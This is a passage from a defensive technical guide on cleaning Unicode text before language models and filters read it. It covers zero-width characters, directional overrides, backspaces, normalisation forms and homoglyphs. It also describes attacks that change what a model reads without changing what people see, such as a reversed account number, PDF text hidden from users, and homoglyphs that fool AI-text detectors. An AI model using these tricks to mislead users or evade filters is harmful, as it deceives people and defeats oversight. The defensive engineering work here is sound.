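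|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space (U+200B) | Marks word and line breaks in Thai, Khmer and other scripts without visible spaces | Lines break in the wrong place |
| Zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) | Keeps letters apart in Persian and some Indic scripts | A word changes its meaning or spelling |
| Zero-width joiner (U+200D) | Forms letter groups in Indic scripts and combines emoji | Letters change shape, or one emoji becomes two |
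| Directional controls | Keep Hebrew or Arabic in order beside English | Words or punctuation move |
| Variation selectors | Choose between forms of an emoji or a Chinese character | The default form appears |
| Tag characters | Spell out the region in the flags of England, Scotland and Wales | A plain black flag appears |

A translator that deleted every invisible character would change the meaning of some ordinary text, even with no attacker involved. The clearest example is a Persian word in *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025), from the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the Unicode standard. Stored as U+0646, U+0627, U+0645, U+0647, U+200C, U+0627, U+06CC, the word means "a letter", of the kind people post. Without the zero-width non-joiner, U+200C, it means "names". In Sinhala, the name Sri Lanka contains a zero-width joiner, and deleting it gives the first word an unacceptable shape.

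A service can keep these characters where they have a function and remove them elsewhere. The Unicode Consortium allows a non-joiner between two letters that would otherwise connect, as in Persian. It also allows both the joiner and the non-joiner in certain positions after a virama, a sign in Indic scripts that cancels a consonant's built-in vowel. A joiner in the middle of "money" meets neither condition.

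The Consortium wrote these rules for identifiers, such as usernames and web addresses, and now excludes both joiners from identifiers unless a system deliberately adds them. The rules are still a useful starting point for longer text, but they allow some joiners that the text doesn't need. Tamil, for example, needs a joiner in only one specific case, and most of the other Tamil sequences that the rules permit look the same with or without one.

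Emoji need a separate rule because some contain invisible characters. The emoji of a woman at a computer is a woman and a laptop linked by a zero-width joiner. The Scottish flag is a black flag followed by tag characters for the letters gbsct and a closing tag. In a draft of its identifier rules, the Unicode Consortium (2022) advised systems that accept emoji to allow these invisible characters only in the sequences its emoji standard defines.

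Variation selectors are easier to check. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters*, a variation selector affects the display only if its combination with the preceding character is on one of three published lists. A filter can delete any other variation selector without changing how the text looks.

Directional controls are harder to classify as good or bad. Unicode has twelve, of which three are single marks that determine the direction of nearby punctuation and nine open or close a stretch of text. These nine include overrides, such as U+202E, and isolates, which let a phrase run in its own direction without affecting the rest of the line.

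Banning overrides stops the simplest reordering attack, but Boucher shows that an attacker can still display text in almost any order by nesting isolates. For example, if the stored text is "Alice pays Bob", with each name in a left-to-right isolate and the whole sentence in a right-to-left one, the screen shows "Bob pays Alice". Hebrew and Arabic writers need isolates, so a service for them can't simply ban isolates too.

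Some control characters are even more ordinary, such as tabs and line breaks, which belong to the same group as backspace. The carriage return can hide text on some displays, but it also appears at the end of every line in many Windows files, so a filter that rejected it everywhere would block a lot of normal text.

### Choosing a response

When a filter finds a suspicious character, it can reject the text, remove the character, convert it to something safer, warn someone or let it through.

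| Response | Cost to honest users | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | People whose language needs the character, or who pasted it unknowingly, can't use the service | Plant the character in someone else's text so that the service refuses it |
| Remove | Some words and symbols change | Get the service to delete part of a message |
| Convert | Some correct text changes | Use a character that the conversion does not cover |
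| Warn | Frequent warnings waste time, and people start to ignore them | Succeed whenever nobody acts on the warning |
| Pass through | None from the filter, but they receive any corrupted output | Use the original attack unchanged |

Removal works well against zero-width characters. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested it on detectors of AI-written text. Inserted zero-width characters had caused one detector to misclassify 98.5% of the human-written texts as AI-written. Removing the characters reduced this to 1% and restored 97% of documents byte for byte.

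Conversion affects more unattacked text. In the same study, replacing look-alike characters using a table of 47 pairs changed 3% of unattacked documents. An alternative to the table changed 15%.

Removing the wrong amount of text can be worse than doing nothing. Suppose an attacker writes the "not" in "do not send money" with a Cyrillic о. A filter that drops words that mix alphabets would leave "do send money". Boucher warns that discarding such words creates a new way to attack, and suggests many services should stop and raise an alarm instead.

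Unicode's annotation characters cause a similar problem. They mark a note attached to a piece of text, and if a filter deletes only the markers, the note becomes part of the sentence. The Unicode Consortium warns that this can reverse the meaning, and advises either removing the note along with its markers or keeping both.

Deleting characters after filtering can also let a blocked word through. If an unknown character splits the word "kill", the word passes a filter that looks for "kill", and a later step that deletes the character restores it. The Unicode Consortium recommends replacing noncharacters, which are code points that Unicode reserves for a program's internal use, with the visible replacement character U+FFFD.

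Boucher proposes that the service convert text containing directional and deletion controls into what the screen would show, and store the result. This suits English text but needs more care in Hebrew and Arabic. Unicode stores those scripts in reading order, so a program that copied the letters from left to right as they appear on screen would store each word backwards.

Boucher also tested a more general conversion, which renders the text as an image and reads it back with OCR. In his test, it stopped all the invisible-character, reordering and deletion attacks and most of the homoglyph attacks, but OCR mistakes lowered the BLEU score for unaltered text by 6.2%.

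Passing characters through makes sense if the model can handle them. A builder could add invisible characters to the tokeniser's dictionary so they no longer become unknown-word markers. Boucher doubts this is enough, because the extra tokens still make the text unlike most of the model's training data, and reordered text stays in the wrong order.

### A policy for four services

The best response depends on who sent the text and whether they can still correct it. The policies below assume that the bank's chatbot handles only English and the other three services accept many languages.

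| Service | Zero-width and tag characters | Directional controls | Backspace and delete | Words that mix alphabets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | Keep where a script or emoji needs them, remove elsewhere | Convert in English; in Hebrew and Arabic, keep marks and isolates but reject overrides | Reject | Translate with a warning |
| Moderation filter | Same as the translator | Same as the translator, but send overrides to a reviewer | Reject | Send to a reviewer |
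| Web search engine | Ignore when matching, except where a script needs them | Ignore when matching | Remove | Convert for matching |
| Bank's chatbot | Remove | Reject and ask the customer to retype | Reject | Ask the customer to confirm |

The translator has the least freedom, since it has to preserve meaning in every language it offers. Its policy still lets someone use isolates to reorder whole words in Hebrew or Arabic text, so the translator should show a warning when isolates change the order of names or numbers.

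A moderation filter returns a score rather than text, so small spelling changes in its working copy do little harm. However, it has to expect deliberate evasion. Human review of every unusual post would be expensive on a large network, so the operator may need to limit review to posts with overrides or mixed alphabets.

Search engine operators can't ask a crawled page's author to retype it, and rejecting the page would hide it from everyone who uses the search engine. The Unicode Consortium advises programs to ignore directional controls and, in most scripts, joiners when matching text. The search engine can still keep the original text for display.

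The bank can be the strictest. Its customer is present and can retype a message, and a wrong account number could cost that person a lot of money. If the bank later offers the chatbot in Persian, it will have to stop removing the non-joiner.

These are starting points, and an operator should measure how much honest text each rule rejects before enforcing it.

### One version for the filter, the model and the reviewer

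A policy fails if different parts of the service apply it to different copies of the text. If a moderation filter checks a comment before a later step removes its hidden characters, the filter may miss abuse that readers then see in the cleaned comment on the website. If a translation service cleans only the copy it checks, the model still receives the uncleaned text and mistranslates it.

People are part of this problem because they normally judge the displayed text. In one of Boucher's examples, a short Python program appears to take 50 from Alice's bank balance of 100, but a directional control makes a working "return" command look like part of a comment. Python runs the command and leaves the function early, so the balance stays at 100. A reviewer who read the program on screen could approve it without realising this.

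The service should produce one cleaned version of the text and use it for the filter, the model and the human reviewer. It should also keep the original as evidence and for appeals. The reviewer needs to know what changed, so the review screen can mark each place where cleaning removed or converted a character. The Unicode Consortium mentions a "Show Hidden" mode that displays normally invisible characters as special symbols.

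An operator also has to check that the service always reads files in the same way. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* tested PDFs in Google's Gemini web chat. Gemini appeared to read shorter files as page images, which excluded text that users couldn't see. At 120 pages it appeared to switch to extracting the stored text, which included the hidden text, and the interface didn't show users that anything had changed.

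## Putting text into one standard form

Once an operator has decided which characters to allow, a program has to apply that policy to every incoming text. The order of the steps matters, because one step can create characters that an earlier check would have caught, or destroy information that a later step needs. A safe order is:

1. Decode the bytes strictly and reject text that contains malformed ones.
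2. Resolve or reject deletion controls.
3. Resolve or reject directional controls.
4. Remove invisible characters that the policy does not allow.
5. Apply Unicode normalisation, which converts equivalent encodings of a text into one standard form.
6. Check the result against the policy again.
7. Run the filters and the tokeniser.

Resolving a control means carrying out its effect and storing the result, so that the stored text matches what the reader saw.

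### Why the check comes after the conversion

MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses. Entry 180, *CWE-180*, covers programs that validate input before converting it to a standard form. In its example, a program is meant to let visitors open files only in the folder `/safe_dir/`, so it checks that the requested path starts with that name. A request for `/safe_dir/../` passes the check. The program then converts the path, and because two dots mean "go up one folder", the result is `/`, the top of the file system. The fix is to convert the path before checking it.

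Unicode normalisation can create the same vulnerability. The character U+2025 looks like two dots, and one kind of normalisation turns it into two ordinary full stops. A program that searches for full stops before normalising will therefore miss it. Similarly, a moderation filter that searches for "kill" before normalising will miss "ｋｉｌｌ" written in full-width letters, which exist for use beside Chinese and Japanese characters. Normalisation then turns these letters into the blocked word.

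Deleting characters after a check causes a similar fault, which MITRE catalogues separately as validating before filtering. A service can still run quick checks early, such as rejecting an enormous file, as long as it doesn't rely on them for safety.

The conversions also have to run in the right order. Deletions come before directional controls because reversing a text moves its backspaces. Suppose the stored text is U+202E, a, b, X, U+0008, c. The display erases the X and reverses the rest, so the reader sees "cba". A program that reversed the text first would get c, U+0008, X, b, a, and the backspace would then erase the c, leaving "Xba".

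The program processes directional controls before it removes other invisible characters. Directional controls are invisible too, so deleting all invisible characters first would destroy the only evidence that the reader saw the text in a different order from the one stored.

Normalisation comes after the removal of invisible characters because they can block it. Unicode can store é as a single character or as an e followed by a separate accent (U+0301), and normalisation joins the two parts. If an attacker puts a zero-width space (U+200B) between the e and the accent, normalisation can't join them. A program that normalised first and then removed the space would be left with a separate e and accent, which might not match the é in a filter's word list.

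### Decoding the bytes

A strict decoder accepts only the byte sequences that UTF-8 permits. UTF-8 encodes the apostrophe as the single byte 27. An attacker can pad the same number out to two bytes, C0 A7, which UTF-8 forbids. A filter that looks for byte 27 lets these bytes through, and a lenient decoder may then turn them into an apostrophe. CERT CVE's *CWE-180* lists the use of UTF-8 encoding to get past validation among the attacks on this weakness.

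Skipping malformed bytes is not safe either. MITRE describes a database that consumed an extra character whenever a character conversion failed. The extra character could be the escape that kept an apostrophe from ending a piece of data, so losing it made SQL injection possible. A search engine can't reject a whole web page over one bad byte, but it can replace that byte with U+FFFD, the visible replacement character.

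Text in older encodings needs a fixed conversion table. In Shift-JIS, an encoding for Japanese, some tables convert byte 5C to a backslash and others to a yen sign. If the filter uses one table and the model another, they will process different texts. Some old Hebrew files store letters in the order they appear on screen from left to right, so conversion to Unicode may have to move the first character to the end.

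The program should also decode web codes such as `%27` only once. The text `%2527` becomes `%27` after one round of decoding and an apostrophe after two. If the check runs between the rounds, it will miss the apostrophe.

### Repairing deletions

One of the test sentences that Boucher and colleagues used appears on screen as "You are a coward and a fool." The stored version contains five extra letters, each followed by a backspace. The stored form of "are" is a, k, U+0008, r, e. To resolve the backspace, a program reads the characters in order and drops the last one it kept whenever it reaches a backspace:

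| Character read | Text kept so far |
|---|---|
| a | a |
| k | ak |
| U+0008 | a |
| r | ar |
| e | are |

Removing only the backspace would leave "akre", and doing the same throughout the sentence would leave "You akre aq Acoward and a fovJol." The words would still be broken, and the control characters that revealed the attack would be gone. This mistake is easy to make because many programming languages can delete all control characters with a single command.

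The right repair depends on how the reader's display handles the control character. On many terminals, a backspace moves the cursor one place to the left, and the next character overwrites the old one. A letter followed by a backspace at the end of a text therefore stays visible, although the procedure in the table would drop it. Web browsers generally ignore a backspace in a page, so the stray letter shows. A search engine that removes only the backspace from a crawled page therefore keeps the text that the page's readers saw.

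A carriage return is even less predictable. It sends the cursor back to the start of the line, so the text after it overwrites the text before it. In Boucher's example, "Hello" followed by a carriage return and "Goodbye World" displays as "Goodbye World". A longer first word would be only partly covered, so "Goodbye" followed by a carriage return and "Hello" would display as "Helloye".

Since the correct result varies, rejecting the text is simpler wherever the user can retype it. Boucher and colleagues suspect that few services have a valid use for deletion characters, so rejection should inconvenience few people. Before checking for these characters, the program should convert each Windows line ending (a carriage return followed by a line feed) to a single line feed, so that it does not mistake an ordinary file for an attack.

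### Repairing reorderings

Removing a control is also the wrong repair for the altered account number. The reader sees "Send money to account 1234", but the stored sentence ends with U+202E, 4, 3, 2, 1. The French translation depends on what the program does with the control:

| Treatment of U+202E | Characters sent to the translator | Account number in the translation |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it in place | U+202E, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4321 |
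| Remove it | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4321 |
| Resolve it | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1234 |
| Reject the text | None | None |

Removing the control character produces the same wrong number as the attack and leaves an ordinary sentence with no sign of tampering.

Removing directional controls can work if it happens before the user reads the text. For services with a screen, Boucher and colleagues suggest stripping the controls from the input as the service displays it. The user would then see 4321 and could notice that the number was wrong. When a program receives text from another program, no user is there to check it, so the receiving program has to resolve the controls or refuse the text.

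To resolve directional controls, the program runs Unicode's Bidirectional Algorithm and stores the resulting order. The algorithm gives every character a level. Text on even levels runs left to right, and text on odd levels runs right to left. Starting from the highest level, the program reverses each unbroken run of characters at that level or above, then moves down a level and repeats, finishing with level 1. The account number's digits are on level 1, so the program reverses them once.

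Boucher gives a nested example, in which a right-to-left isolate contains two left-to-right ones:

U+2067, U+2066, a, b, c, U+2069, U+2066, d, e, f, U+2069, U+2069

U+2067 opens a right-to-left isolate, U+2066 opens a left-to-right one, and U+2069 closes the most recently opened isolate that is still open. The letters are on level 2 and the outer isolate is on level 1. Reversing the groups "abc" and "def" separately gives "cba" and "fed". Reversing everything inside the outer isolate then gives "defabc", which appears on the screen.

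The program also has to swap paired symbols. Unicode mirrors brackets and inequality signs in right-to-left text, so that an opening bracket still faces the words it encloses. If the text is U+202E followed by "7 < 5", the screen shows "5 > 7". A program that reversed the characters without mirroring the sign would store "5 < 7", the opposite of what the reader saw.

Even a carefully written program can't always reproduce what the reader sees. Boucher found that programs sometimes handle particular sequences of directional controls differently. The algorithm also reorders each displayed line separately, so a long reversed passage can appear in one order on a phone and another on a wide monitor. In Hebrew and Arabic, copying the displayed order would corrupt correct text. Resolving is therefore best kept for short text in left-to-right scripts, and a service that handles payments should reject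 the text instead. In the account example, one message contains two possible account numbers, and the service can't determine which one the customer meant.

Boucher and colleagues tested a defence that reads text back from an image, but it does not avoid this work. They resolved the control sequences in Python before drawing each image, so the defence's complete success against deletions depended at least partly on that step. The OCR program, which they had tuned to the font used in the images, also misread homoglyphs more often than ordinary letters, so the defence weakened as the number of homoglyphs grew.

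### Why a larger tokeniser vocabulary does not fix the order

Boucher argues that adding the unusual characters to the tokeniser's dictionary would leave reordered text in the wrong order. A tokeniser with an entry for U+202E would produce a unit for that control character instead of an unknown-word marker, but the digits 4321 would still follow it in their stored order.

A dictionary entry only assigns a number to a character, so the model would have to learn from its training text that U+202E reverses the text that follows, where each reversal ends, how isolates nest and which symbols to mirror. Directional controls are rare in most training text, especially in English, so the model would see few examples. A program that runs the Bidirectional Algorithm applies these rules without training.

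Models that read bytes or single characters have the same problem, because they also receive the text in stored order. Adding an entry for the backspace would not help with deletions either, since the k in "akre" would still reach the model.

### What Unicode normalisation changes

Once the controls and unwanted invisible characters are gone, the text may still contain different encodings of the same letter. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) defines two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent sequences, such as é and an e followed by U+0301, represent the same character and should always look the same. Compatibility equivalents, such as ⁵ and 5, represent the same underlying character but may look different.

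NFC, or Normalization Form C, makes canonically equivalent sequences identical. It works in three stages, which a D with one dot above it and one below shows well:

1. The program takes composite characters apart. If the stored text is U+1E0A, a D with a dot above, followed by U+0323, a dot below, it becomes U+0044, U+0307, U+0323: a plain D and two separate dots.
2. It sorts the marks into a fixed order. The dot below goes first, which gives U+0044, U+0323, U+0307.
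3. It joins characters where Unicode has a suitable composite. The D and the dot below become U+1E0C, and the dot above stays separate.

Storing the same letter with its dots in the other order would give the same result. NFC also replaces a few duplicate symbols, such as the ohm sign, with the ordinary letters they copy.

NFKC follows the same stages but also replaces compatibility equivalents. The K stands for "compatibility", because C already stood for "composition". The related forms NFD and NFKD stop before the joining stage, so they leave accents as separate characters.

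Microsoft's *Using Unicode Normalization to Represent Strings* notes that all four forms preserve case. The Unicode standard therefore defines another conversion, NFKC_Casefold, for matching text. It replaces compatibility equivalents, converts capitals to lowercase, deletes characters that Unicode treats as ignorable in display, and puts the result into NFC.

| Stored text | NFC | NFKC | NFKC_Casefold |
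|---|---|---|---|
| e, U+0301 | é | é | é |
| Ligature ﬁ (U+FB01) | Unchanged | fi | fi |
| Henry Ⅳ, with the single character U+2163 | Unchanged | Henry IV | henry iv |
| 2⁵ | Unchanged | 25 | 25 |
| Polish | Unchanged | Unchanged | polish |
| m, o, U+200B, n, e, y | Unchanged | Unchanged | money |
| U+202E, 4, 3, 2, 1 | Unchanged | Unchanged | 4321 |
| paypal with a Cyrillic а (U+0430) | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

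NFC and NFKC leave zero-width spaces and directional controls in the text, so an operator who relies on normalisation alone remains vulnerable to most of the attacks from 2021. NFKC_Casefold removes these characters without resolving them first, so if it runs before the directional step, it turns the altered account number into 4321.

None of the conversions turns a Cyrillic а into a Latin a, so look-alikes need their own mapping. Unicode treats the two as different letters, and *Equivalence, Mapping, and Normalization* (Dürst, 2020) lists confusable characters separately from both kinds of equivalence.

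### What compatibility conversion can destroy

The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC and NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". It compares them to lowercasing, which helps with matching but can remove distinctions that matter.

NFKC can change what a text means, most clearly when the text contains numbers. It turns 10⁵, or 100,000, into 105. It turns the single character ¼ into a 1, a fraction slash and a 4, so 1¼ cups of flour in a recipe becomes 11⁄4 cups. Mathematicians also use different styles of the same letter to stand for different quantities, and NFKC turns them all into the plain letter.

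NFKC_Casefold loses more information than NFKC. The German words *Maße* (dimensions) and *Masse* (mass) both become "masse", and "US" becomes "us". It also deletes the zero-width non-joiner that Persian spelling requires.

NFC is therefore the best default for a translator. The World Wide Web Consortium recommends it for all web content, and it leaves ordinary English and most Western European text unchanged. A moderation filter can use NFKC, because it only uses the converted text to compute a score. A search engine can use NFKC_Casefold for matching if it makes exceptions for scripts that need joiners. Neither should show the converted text to users as if it were the original.

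NFKC is a poor choice for a bank's account numbers and amounts, even though it converts full-width digits to ordinary ones. It also converts superscripts, so a customer who typed £10², with the ² as a footnote mark, could end up paying £102. The bank should accept only the digits 0 to 9 in those fields, which every normalisation form leaves unchanged, and ask the customer to retype anything else.

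Operators should also check whether their other components normalise text. Some tokenisers apply a version of NFKC, and no later step can restore the distinctions this removes. According to the Unicode Consortium, any chain of normalisations that includes a compatibility form has the same effect as a single compatibility normalisation.

### The procedure as a program

The pseudocode below puts the steps together. The policy decides whether each control is resolved or rejected and which normalisation form to use.

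```
function clean(data, policy):
    save_raw(data)
    text = decode_strictly(data)            # malformed bytes: reject
    text = replace(text, CR + LF, LF)       # Windows line endings
    text = fix_deletions(text, policy)      # resolve or reject
    text = fix_directions(text, policy)     # resolve or reject
    text = remove_invisible(text, policy)
    text = normalise(text, policy.form)
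    if not allowed(text, policy):
        reject
    return text
```

Running the cleaning steps a second time on their own output should change nothing. Unicode's normalisation forms have this property, but a complete procedure may not. For example, Korean text can contain an invisible filler character, U+3164, which NFKC converts into another invisible filler, U+1160. If the policy removes U+1160 but not U+3164, the removal step leaves U+3164 in place and normalisation then turns it into the forbidden U+1160. The final check catches this. The program can then reject the text or repeat the steps from the removal of invisible characters, but it should limit the number of repeats so that an attacker can't keep it running. It should never decode web codes again, for the reason shown by the `%2527` example.

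Joining two normalised texts can produce one that is not normalised. If a service adds a customer's message to the end of its own text, and the message begins with a separate accent, the accent attaches to the last letter of the service's text. The service should therefore normalise again after the last join. The Unicode Consortium notes that only the characters around the boundary need processing. Pieces of a normalised text are still normalised, so a service can split a long document without normalising it again.

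Length limits also need to be checked after conversion. The Unicode Consortium guarantees that canonical decomposition never makes a text more than three times as long. Compatibility conversion can lengthen it much more. For example, NFKC turns the single Arabic character U+FDFA, a phrase of blessing, into 18 characters. An attacker could fill a message with this character to get past a limit that applies only to the original text.

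NFC takes little computation. A program can look up each character in a table that shows whether it can appear in normalised text, and most texts need no conversion.

A subtler mismatch can occur when components use different versions of Unicode. Normalising a text gives the same result in two versions only if both define all its characters. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) covers version 18.0 and dates from August 2026, while the edition for version 17.0 dates from July 2025. A filter that uses the older version may leave a new character unchanged, and a later component that uses the newer version may then convert it. The operator can avoid this by using one version throughout the service or by rejecting characters that the service's version does not define.

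### Keeping track of positions

Many services report where something occurs in a text. A model that finds names may report one at characters 22 to 25, and a moderation screen may highlight an insult. Those positions refer to the cleaned text, so they will be wrong for the original if cleaning has added, removed or moved anything.

The program should record where each cleaned character came from. In the account example, counting from zero, the control U+202E is character 22 of the stored sentence. Resolving it gives this record:

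| Cleaned character | Position in cleaned text | Position in stored text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 26 |
| 2 | 23 | 25 |
| 3 | 24 | 24 |
| 4 | 25 | 23 |

Normalisation complicates the record of original positions because it can merge several characters into one or split one into several. When an e and a separate accent become é, the record must store both original positions. When the ligature ﬁ becomes f and i, both letters map to the ligature's original position.

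The components must also count text in the same units. The grinning face emoji is one code point, but it takes four bytes in UTF-8 and two units in UTF-16, which Java and JavaScript use for text. If a Python program counts code points and a web page counts UTF-16 units, every highlight after the emoji will be one place out.

### Keeping the raw text

The service should save the original bytes before cleaning starts, rather than the decoded text, because decoding may already have replaced or dropped something. It should also record which versions of the policy and of Unicode it used, so an investigator can reproduce the conversion.

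The saved text is still dangerous to display. An investigator who prints the stored form of "are" on a terminal may see a normal word, because the terminal carries out the backspace instead of showing it. The investigation tool should show each control character as a visible code, such as `a k [U+0008] r e`. The operator should prevent later components from reading the raw copy by mistake. Because that copy may contain private messages, the operator should also restrict access to it and set a date for deleting it.

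### Comparing raw and converted text

A service that has both versions can also detect attacks by comparing the raw text with the converted text and raising an alert when they differ. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) recommends more broadly that a system built on a language model treat decoded or converted content as untrusted until the system has explicitly reclassified it.

The study offers little evidence on how well such defences work. Schwarz, an independent researcher working alone, catalogued 41 patterns of risk, most of them with tests on commercial models, in text-only sessions between 20 August and 10 September 2025. The named systems were DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Microsoft's small model Phi-3-mini, and companies have released much stronger models since. The tests examined how models respond to unusual input, not how well a defence works in use. Schwarz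 also states that *Countermind*, the companion design for a set of defences, still needs an empirical evaluation.

The comparison is easy to add and would catch some cleaning mistakes. If a program wrongly removed U+202E from the account number instead of resolving it, the original and cleaned versions would still differ by one character, and an alert could stop the payment. The program has to compare code points, because the original and a correctly resolved version look the same on screen.

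Alerting on every difference would be a nuisance, because conversion also changes legitimate text. At the 3% rate that *Attacking Only Half the Data* measured for look-alike replacement, a service handling a million texts a day would get 30,000 false alerts. Even NFC changes a text when software stores accents separately from their letters.

An operator could reduce the number of alerts by recording which step made each change. Joining an accent to its letter needs no response. A backspace or a directional override in an English sentence is rare enough to justify an alert every time. People often copy zero-width spaces from web pages without knowing, so the operator might look for several inside ordinary words before raising an alert.

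The comparison also misses any attack text that the conversion does not change. If the service uses NFKC and does not handle look-alikes separately, "paypal" with a Cyrillic а is the same before and after conversion.

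## Handling look-alike characters

Homoglyphs are the hardest of the four kinds of imperceptible change to clean up, because each one is an ordinary letter in some language. A program can reject a backspace or delete a stray zero-width space by a fixed rule, but the same rule for the Cyrillic а (U+0430) would block or damage almost every Russian sentence. The program has to check whether the letter belongs in the word where it appears.

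Similarity is also a matter of degree. IANA, the body that coordinates internet addresses, hosts a table called *cross script homoglyphs 01*. It describes the Latin e as identical to the Cyrillic U+0435, the Latin l as "frequently identical" to U+04CF, and the Latin h as "not always distinct" from one Cyrillic letter and one Armenian letter. Filter designers have to decide how similar two characters must be to count as the same.

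Removing invisible characters gives attackers a reason to use homoglyphs instead. In *Hijacking Text Heritage*, Dilworth (2026) describes TraceTarnish, a tool that disguises a writer's style so that software can't identify who wrote a text. It does this partly by inserting zero-width characters, and Dilworth proposes homoglyphs as the alternative for services that clean their input more thoroughly. His aim is to protect privacy, so a homoglyph in a word doesn't prove that the writer means harm.

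Dilworth also summarises an experiment by Creo and colleagues on software that detects AI-written text. They replaced 5% to 20% of the characters with homoglyphs, or every character that had one. Replacing 10% changed the tokenisation 70% of the time, and the detectors misclassified texts as a result. The 70% probably refers to short pieces of text, since replacing one letter normally changes how a word is tokenised.

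### Finding mixed alphabets within a word

People who speak several languages often mix alphabets in a sentence but rarely within a word. Boucher contrasts "Hello папа", an English word followed by a Russian one, with "Hello пaпa", which looks the same but is suspicious because its second word combines the Cyrillic п with the Latin a.

Boucher suggests sorting Unicode's named blocks of characters, such as "Basic Latin" and "Cyrillic", into groups by alphabet. Unicode also publishes data on which scripts each character belongs to, which saves most of that work. The Unicode Consortium uses the data in this test:

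1. Look up the set of scripts for each character.
2. Count digits, punctuation and other shared characters as belonging to every script.
3. Add writing systems that combine several scripts. Japanese uses three, so a character from any of them also counts as Japanese.
4. Find the scripts that all the characters have in common. If there are none, the text is mixed.

The Consortium's own examples show what the test catches and what it misses:

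| Text | Scripts of its characters | In common | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Latin | Latin | Single script |
| Сirсlе, with С, с and е from Cyrillic | Latin and Cyrillic | None | Mixed |
| СігсӀе, all in Cyrillic | Cyrillic | Cyrillic | Single script |
| Circ1e, with the digit 1 | Latin, and one shared character | Latin | Single script |
| ねガ | Two Japanese scripts | Japanese | Single script |

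The test comes from the Unicode Consortium's security standard for identifiers. The Consortium points out that excluding a character from identifiers does not affect its use in general text. A service that checks whole sentences should therefore split them into words first and decide which mixtures of scripts to accept.

The standard defines several levels of strictness. Its "moderately restrictive" level allows Latin letters alongside one other widely used script, except Greek and Cyrillic. It also allows Latin with the full set of Japanese scripts. This level suits a translation service because Japanese and Thai writers often put a Latin brand name directly beside their own letters, with no space.

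A check for mixed scripts still flags some legitimate words, such as "Ωmega" and "HλLF-LIFE", which the Unicode Consortium gives as examples of deliberate mixtures. Normalisation can also create a mixture that the writer didn't type. The micro sign in "5 µm" (U+00B5) is shared across scripts, but NFKC turns it into the Greek letter μ (U+03BC), so the abbreviation for micrometres then mixes Greek with Latin. A service that uses NFKC should run the script check on the unnormalised text.

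### Numbers need their own check

Digits from different writing systems can look alike but have different values. The Bengali digit four, ৪ (U+09EA), resembles an 8. If someone stores an account number as 12৪4, a customer may read it as 1284, while Python would convert it to 1244.

A number with three ordinary digits and one Bengali digit passes the mixed-script test, because ordinary digits count as belonging to every script, including Bengali. The Unicode Consortium therefore defines a separate test for numbers. The program replaces each digit with the zero from the same digit system, and if the resulting zeros differ, the number mixes systems. In this example, three digits become the ordinary zero and one becomes the Bengali zero.

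A bank that accepts only the digits 0 to 9 in its account field does not need the test there. The test is useful for amounts and dates inside ordinary sentences, where a translator must accept digits from many languages.

### What to do with a flagged word

Dropping a flagged word can reverse a sentence's meaning, as in the earlier "do not send money" example. If a service can't stop and raise an alarm instead, Boucher suggests finding the alphabet most of the word's letters come from and replacing the others with their look-alikes in that alphabet.

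If the second letter of "paypal" is a Cyrillic а (U+0430) and the other five are Latin, the program would replace the Cyrillic letter with a Latin a before passing the word on. This changes much less than running a replacement table over the whole text, and it leaves Russian words in the same sentence alone.

However, the attacker controls which alphabet has the majority. Someone could write "paypal" with Cyrillic look-alikes for every letter except the l. The program would count five Cyrillic letters and one Latin one, and replace the l with a Cyrillic look-alike. The word would then be wholly Cyrillic, mean nothing in Russian, and no longer trigger the script check.

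It is safer to convert look-alike characters to the script of the language that the user selected or that the rest of the sentence is in. An English-to-French translator would then convert them to Latin letters, however many the attacker had changed. If the right script is unclear from the surrounding text, the service should ask the user or send the word to a reviewer.

### How Unicode compares look-alikes

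An alphabet check can't recognise a forgery that uses only one alphabet. For that, a program has to compare the word with the one it may be imitating. The Unicode Consortium's security standard, UTS #39, does this by converting each text into what it calls a skeleton, and treating two texts as confusable if their skeletons are identical. The procedure is:

1. Put the characters into the order in which a screen would display them, and mirror symbols such as brackets where necessary.
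2. Convert the text to NFD, which separates accents from their letters.
3. Delete characters that normally have no visible form, such as the zero-width space.
4. Replace each remaining character with its prototype, which is one or more characters chosen to represent everything of that shape.
5. Apply NFD again.

The prototypes come from a published table. It turns the Cyrillic а into a Latin a, the digit 1 into a lower-case l, and the single character œ into o followed by e. A character that isn't in the table is its own prototype.

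If a word is stored as p, U+0430, y, p, U+200B, a, l, step 3 removes the zero-width space and step 4 replaces the Cyrillic letter, which leaves "paypal". The ordinary word has the same skeleton, so the program reports a match even though the stored texts differ in two places.

The first step is slow, and the Consortium describes a shortcut that skips it for text without Hebrew, Arabic or other right-to-left letters. A service should take that shortcut only after it has dealt with directional controls, because an override such as U+202E can reverse English letters or digits even in text with no right-to-left letters.

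If one character looks like a second and the second looks like a third, the table gives all three the same prototype. This makes comparison fast, but it can match characters that readers would easily tell apart. For example, the table treats i as equivalent to the dotless ı because the two look the same under an accent.

Skeletons can change between versions of Unicode, so a service that stores them has to recalculate them after an update. The procedure above comes from version 17.0 (September 2025). Version 18.0 followed in August 2026, and the Unicode Consortium's *Proposed Update UTS #39, Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) listed only a clarified term and the removal of outdated text as changes. The older *Unicode Security Considerations* needs more care, because the Consortium has not maintained it since 2014 and it may conflict with newer Unicode standards.

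### Why a model should not read skeletons

Replacing every incoming text with its skeleton is a poor defence, although it would remove most homoglyphs in one step. The Unicode Consortium says that programs should "definitely not" use the mappings to normalise identifiers, and applying them to ordinary sentences would cause even more damage.

In many fonts, the letter m resembles the pair rn, so a comparison has to give both the same skeleton. Each entry in the table starts from a single character, so the table has to turn m into rn rather than rn into m. This surprised michaelbutler, a programmer who reported a possible bug in a software library because its data listed rn as the only look-alike for m and vv as the only one for w.

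| Original text | Skeleton |
|---|---|
| Send money to account 1234 | Send rnoney to account l234 |
| modem | rnodern |
| modern | rnodern |
| сор, Russian for "litter" | cop |

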